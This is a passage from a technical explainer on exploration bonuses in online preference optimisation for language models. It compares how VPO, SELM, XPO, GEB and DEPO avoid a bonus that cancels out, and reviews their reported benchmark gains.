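Yue and colleagues found a clearer expansion when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, instead of waiting for the model to find its own. The trained model beat its base model at every k they tested. Developers of the most capable models don't have a stronger teacher, so they need the policy itself to try responses it would rarely sample, which is the purpose of an exploration bonus.

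## Why do some exploration bonuses fail to change what the model tries?

Most exploration bonuses follow a principle called optimism under uncertainty, which means acting on the most favourable view of the world that still fits the data. Xie and colleagues explain that this helps because the learner earns a large reward if that view is right and finds out if it is wrong.

Suppose people have compared A with B many times but have never seen C. The comparisons determine the gap between A's reward and B's, but they fit equally well whether C's reward is −3 or 3. An optimistic learner assumes that C is good and tries it, so people can then judge whether it is. It is hard to find a training term that makes the learner optimistic about C, and one natural choice has no effect on the policy.

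### A bonus that cancels

The natural choice is to fit the reward model to the comparisons while also preferring rewards that promise a high score. For a given reward r, the best achievable value of the regularised objective is β log Z, as the first section showed. With a bonus weight κ, the reward model would therefore minimise

comparison loss(r) − κ β log Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

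Training can raise this bonus indefinitely, without the policy trying anything new, by adding the same constant to every reward. The bonus looks reasonable because raising the reward of an untested response raises Z, but adding a constant to every reward also raises Z. That changes neither the comparison loss nor the optimal policy, because both depend only on reward differences. In the running example at β = 0.5, adding 10 to every reward raises the bonus from 0.247κ to 10.247κ, while A, B and C keep their probabilities of 0.549, 0.446 and 0.0045.

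Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the bonus doesn't affect the resulting policy. They write the reward as DPO does, as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Apart from the factor κ, the bonus then becomes

β log Σ_y π_ref(y) × π(y)/π_ref(y) = β log Σ_y π(y) = β log 1 = 0.

Only the ordinary DPO loss remains, whatever the value of κ.

The proof only works if rewards can shift freely. If a reward model had a maximum output, the bonus would push every reward as high as the comparisons allow. With B better than A, B and C would both end up at the maximum, so C would get the same reward as B, the best tested response. DPO's implicit rewards have no such limit.

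Li and colleagues also work out the bonus for two other penalties, forward KL and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. The table omits constant factors and offsets. It compares the reference model with a policy that answers C a tenth of the time and keeps the same ratio of A to B.

| Penalty | Bonus | At the reference model | With C at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | constant | 0 | 0 |
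| Forward KL | E_ref[log(π/π_ref)] | 0 | −0.10 |
| Hellinger | E_ref[√(π/π_ref)] | 1 | 0.96 |

Under forward KL and the Hellinger distance, the bonus is highest when the policy equals the reference model, so it favours responses the reference model already gives and discourages the policy from trying C.

### Fixing the constant

In May 2024, three groups independently proposed bonuses that avoid the cancellation. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) state the problem with the free constant in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Their method, VPO, requires the average reward under a chosen calibration distribution, π_cal, to be zero, which rules out adding a constant such as 10 to every reward.

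The DPO formula says that r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z for every response. Averaging both sides over π_cal makes the left side zero, so

β log Z = −β E_cal[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The bonus now depends on the policy. With the reference model as π_cal, it is 0.147 in the running example at β = 0.5. Raising C's reward from 1 to 3 increases the bonus to 0.253, because C is so rare that the change adds only 0.002 to the average that VPO subtracts. Raising A's reward by 2 instead lowers the bonus to 0.055, because A has 90% of the weight in that average. The calibrated bonus therefore favours high rewards for rare responses, as long as the comparisons don't contradict them.

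Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) derive nearly the same formula differently in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. Their method, SELM, subtracts the reward of a response drawn from the reference model from each response's reward. Any constant added to both rewards cancels, and the bonus becomes β KL(π_ref‖π). SELM thus rewards forward KL, even though the original RLHF objective penalises reverse KL.

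Li and colleagues say that SELM's change doesn't extend beyond the KL penalty, but a short argument suggests that it does. The policy can always stay at the reference model, where any divergence is zero and the objective equals the reference model's average reward. The best achievable value is therefore never below that average. Subtracting the average gives a bonus that is zero when the reference model is already optimal and positive otherwise. Under forward KL, this relative bonus is

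β E_ref[log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1].

For the policy that answers C a tenth of the time, it equals 0.009β instead of −0.10β. The pull towards the reference model in the table therefore comes partly from the divergence and partly from how the calculation sets the constant.

### What XPO adds

The third method is XPO, by Xie and colleagues. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, asks which is better, and adds the pair to the data. It then minimises

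DPO loss + α Σ_i log π(ỹ_i),

where the ỹ_i are the reference model's responses so far and α is the bonus weight. The extra term lowers the probability of those responses, which leaves more probability for others. Drawing one response from the reference model matters. According to Xie and colleagues, drawing both from the current policy can prevent the algorithm from exploring enough at small β.

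XPO's guarantee replaces the reference model's coverage with coverability, which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover every policy that the network can represent. For three responses, a distribution that gives each a third of the probability has a coverability of 3, whereas the reference model's coverage of C is 1,000. The number of comparisons XPO needs grows in proportion to coverability, so a poor reference model no longer causes the exponentially long wait that Xie and colleagues proved for online DPO. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of bonus to training with a limit on expected cost, and its guarantees also don't depend on the data's coverage.

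VPO's guarantee is weaker at small β. When rewards are linear in known features, its total shortfall over T rounds grows as √T. However, the bound also includes a factor of exp(C/β), where C limits the size of the reward's parameters. For C = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000.

These guarantees assume that training finds the exact minimum, which is difficult. XPO's objective is not convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks. The gradient also shows why rare responses remain hard to find. If each response has its own logit, then after t rounds the bonus pushes the logit of y upwards with strength

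α(tπ(y) − n(y)),

where n(y) counts how often y appeared among the reference model's samples. If C has a probability of 0.001 and is absent from 100 samples, the push is 0.1α. For a response with a probability of one in a billion, it is only 0.0000001α. The bonus does favour responses that the samples have missed, but at first it pushes the rarest ones least.

### What counts as optimism?

Li and colleagues offer a formal test. Let π_s be the mixture of policies that generated the data so far. A bonus is optimistic if

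∂/∂π_s(y) [∂ bonus/∂π(y)] < 0.

In words, the bonus should push harder for a response that earlier policies produced less often. Nobody can compute π_s exactly for a language model, so π_ref stands in for it. The SELM bonus passes this test because its derivative with respect to π(y), −βπ_ref(y)/π(y), becomes more negative as π_ref(y) rises. The forward KL bonus in the table fails because it has the opposite sign.

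This definition is useful for catching a wrong sign, but it measures only how rare a response is. Optimism should also account for how uncertain the response's reward is and how good it might be. A gibberish string with a reference probability of 10^−30 would get the strongest push, even if hundreds of comparisons had shown that people dislike gibberish. After several rounds, the policy may also have tried responses that the reference model rarely gives, which makes π_ref a poor substitute for π_s.

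The test also doesn't guarantee that the bonus moves the policy. On average, SELM's bonus changes the logit of a response y in proportion to π(y) − π_ref(y), which is zero for every response when training starts at the reference model. Once the comparisons have moved the policy, the bonus amplifies the change by raising the logits of responses that have become more likely and lowering the logits of those that have become less likely. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a bias towards responses with a high implicit reward, which is narrower than a search for anything new.

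### Which sign explores?

XPO, SELM and the online version of VPO all lower the likelihood of responses typical of the reference or calibration distribution. XPO and VPO minimise a loss that contains +log π, while SELM maximises an objective that contains −log π, which has the same effect on the policy.

Reversing the sign gives pessimism, which suits a fixed dataset. The policy from the section on fixed preferences that answers C 99% of the time fits comparisons of A and B as well as the reference model does. However, it lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's responses by 4.6, and the sign decides how training treats that difference:

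| Term added to the minimised loss | Effect on the loss of the policy that favours C | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| +α E_ref[log π] | 4.6α lower | New comparisons during training |
| −α E_ref[log π] | 4.6α higher | A fixed dataset |

Favouring C is useful when new comparisons are being collected, because people soon judge it. If the dataset is fixed, nobody judges C, so the policy could keep giving harmful answers without correction.

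The offline version of VPO uses the pessimistic sign. Mei and colleagues show that its policy maximises the value under the worst reward that still fits the data reasonably well. If the calibration distribution consists of preferred responses, the extra term resembles the SFT term that some researchers add to DPO. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, DPO's accuracy fell significantly after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady.

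Like the reversed rewards and penalties described earlier, a wrong sign here doesn't crash the program. Training instead favours familiar responses when it should encourage exploration, or untested ones when it should encourage caution. Later summaries of these methods can also get the sign wrong. Li and colleagues write the bonus in XPO and SELM as κ E_ref[log π], which is optimistic only if training minimises it, but their framework maximises bonuses. Their more detailed derivation gives the correct sign.

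### How much weight should the bonus get?

XPO is effectively ordinary DPO if the bonus's weight, α, is too small, but a bonus with too large a weight can outweigh people's judgements. Suppose that XPO has run for ten rounds at β = 0.5, that the reference model's sample was A every time, and that nobody has yet judged C. The bonus favours a policy that answers C 99% of the time over the reference model by 10 × 4.6α, or 46α. Then A beats C in a comparison. The DPO loss on that comparison is 0.69 for the reference model and 5.75 for the policy that favours C, a difference of 5.06. At α = 0.01, the bonus is only 0.46, so the reference model scores better overall. At α = 1, the bonus is 46, so the policy that favours C still scores better even though C lost.

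In theory, the right weight for XPO's exploration bonus shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, but developers tune it in practice. SELM behaved much like DPO when its bonus had a weight of 0.0001, and a large weight made it too optimistic to be effective.

The results of VPO's summarisation experiment are less clear. Mei and colleagues compared weights of 0.01 and 0.1 on Reddit posts, with a language model as the judge. The larger weight made the win rate over the initial model fluctuate more during training, but it gave better results in direct comparisons with online DPO. In a simulation with ten possible responses, a suitable weight also performed slightly worse in the first 100 rounds and better later. Researchers who stop an evaluation early could therefore reject a bonus that would have helped.

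### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues' own method, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), changes the reward inside the bonus so that it depends on the reference model's probabilities. This offsets the pull of the divergence. Under reverse KL, after simplification, the bonus is

E_ref[u(y)],

where u(y) can be any quantity greater than 1 that falls as π(y) rises. Training maximises the bonus, so it lowers the probability of responses that the reference model often gives. Li and colleagues test three choices: 2 − π(y), 1/π(y) and 1 + arctanh(1 − π(y)). Choosing 1 − log π(y) gives the bonus used by XPO and SELM. Similar formulas work for forward KL and the Hellinger distance.

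The choice of u matters for long responses. A whole response may have a probability of 10^−40. If that falls by a factor of ten, −log π rises by 2.3, while 2 − π barely changes and 1/π rises by 9 × 10^40. This makes 2 − π and 1/π hard to use on whole-response probabilities without rescaling, for example by averaging over tokens. In the paper's mathematics experiment, the weights for the three choices ranged from 0.000005 to 50. Li and colleagues recommend looking at the ratio of the weighted bonus to the main loss rather than at the weight alone. Results were stable when this ratio was between 0.000001 and 0.01.

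They illustrate the method with a simulated choice among 1,000 actions, in which the best action starts with a very low probability. Each policy trained for 5,000 steps, with 64 samples per step. DPO converged on a worse action because it never sampled the best one, while all three versions of GEB found it. They designed the problem to make passive exploration fail, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often the same difficulty arises in language models.

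### How much do the bonuses help language models?

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a Mistral and a Llama model for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using preferences from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives each model's win rate (%) against its starting model after training with a reverse KL penalty.

| Training | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
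| Bonus that cancels | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, 2 − π | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB, arctanh | 79.71 | 74.98 |

The cancelled bonus gives exactly the same results as DPO because the two losses are identical. The other penalties are a more informative test. Under the Hellinger distance, the uncorrected bonus lowered the win rate from 72.69% to 71.54% for Mistral and from 71.11% to 68.17% for Llama. Under forward KL, it lowered Mistral's win rate from 51.11% to 47.53% but slightly raised Llama's. Three of the four results fit the prediction that this bonus hinders the policy.

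GEB still beat DPO when the runs were repeated five times. With the best version of GEB for each model, the average rose from 77.5% to 80.6% for Mistral and from 72.9% to 74.6% for Llama. GEB's advantage over the earlier bonuses is less certain, because its best version beat XPO by only 1.3 points on Mistral and SELM by 0.8 on Llama, while repeated runs of the same method typically varied by about one point. GEB's best results were also selected from three versions and several weights.

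Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid making preferred ones less likely. This restriction raised the Mistral win rate of the 2 − π version from 79.78% to 81.00%. They argue that rejected responses lie in rarely visited regions, but a response can be common and still lose a comparison. DPO also already lowers the probability of rejected responses, so some of the gain from the bonus could come from a stronger push against them rather than from exploration.

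The measured change in the responses was small. The policies trained with GEB sampled more responses to which the reference model gave low probability, but the share of distinct two-word sequences in their text rose from 27.0% to at most 27.4%, and one of the three versions scored slightly below DPO. GPT-4 rated the text about as coherent as DPO's, so the bonus didn't make the policies produce gibberish.

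The gains were larger on hard mathematics. Li and colleagues started with 17,000 problems and removed the 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, leaving problems whose correct answers are harder to sample. The figures are the percentage of test problems solved within 16 attempts.

| Training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 | 56.94 |
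| GEB, 2 − π | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 | 61.87 |
| GEB, 1/π | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 | 62.75 |
| GEB, arctanh | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 | 62.26 |

This is the strongest evidence that a bonus helps when good responses are rare. It doesn't show that GEB is better than XPO, SELM or VPO on such problems, because the only baseline was DPO. Every training pair also contained one correct answer, so the policy had to sample a correct answer to a problem before that problem could contribute to training.

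Earlier tests of the other bonuses also found modest gains. On AlpacaEval 2, SELM's win rate after three rounds was 24.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, compared with 22.2% for iterative DPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it was 34.7%, compared with 33.2%. VPO led iterative DPO after the first round with Zephyr (22.5% against 20.5%), but after the third round both scored 22.2%.

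Xie and colleagues tested whether XPO could reduce the data needed. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, generating two responses per prompt. They compared the result with a published model whose developers had generated eight responses per prompt and kept the best and worst.

| Model | Responses per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
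| Iterative DPO | 2 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO | 2 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Published model | 8 | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO did better than the published model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, and worse on the other two tests. Its lead over iterative DPO on the chat tests was just over 2 points, but Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move those scores by 3 to 4 points. The saving is also in generated responses rather than training pairs, since choosing the best and worst of eight responses still produces one pair per prompt.

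### Tracking uncertainty directly

None of these bonuses records which comparisons have already taken place in enough detail to say how uncertain a particular reward is. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a policy may consequently abandon a promising kind of response after a few unlucky comparisons. Their method, DEPO, represents each pair of responses by the difference ψ between their internal vectors in a frozen copy of the model. It then computes an uncertainty radius,

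γ √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where V = λI + Σ_s ψ_s ψ_sᵀ.

The sum covers all past comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and γ and λ are positive numbers. If λ = 1 and ψ has length 1, the radius starts at γ and falls to γ/10 after 99 comparisons in the same direction. A pair that differs in a new way keeps a large radius.

DEPO adds the radius inside a sigmoid that also contains the policy's log-ratios. The radius doesn't depend on the policy, so for stored responses it affects training only through the sigmoid's slope. At a log-ratio of zero, raising the radius from 0 to 2 cuts the slope from 0.25 to 0.10. With the sign implied by DEPO's definition, training lowers the probability of familiar responses more than that of uncertain ones, as optimism requires. The practical objective in the paper has the opposite sign, which would raise the probability of familiar responses most. This may be a misprint,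 since the paper reports consistent gains over strong baselines, but anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign.

A learner can also use uncertainty to decide which responses people should compare, without adding a bonus to the policy's loss. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Their reward model has several output heads that together represent uncertainty about the reward, and the algorithm uses that uncertainty to choose informative pairs. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the human judgements. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons would match a billion offline, an extrapolation far beyond their data.

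Exploration accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The offline baseline never collected comparisons on its improved policy, while the new method updated both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts. It also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which raised the probability of sampled responses and prevented the late collapse that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier online algorithms. They also tried updating the policy without a reward model, as DPO-based methods do. The best version of this improved somewhat on offline RLHF but wasn't competitive with online training that used a reward model.
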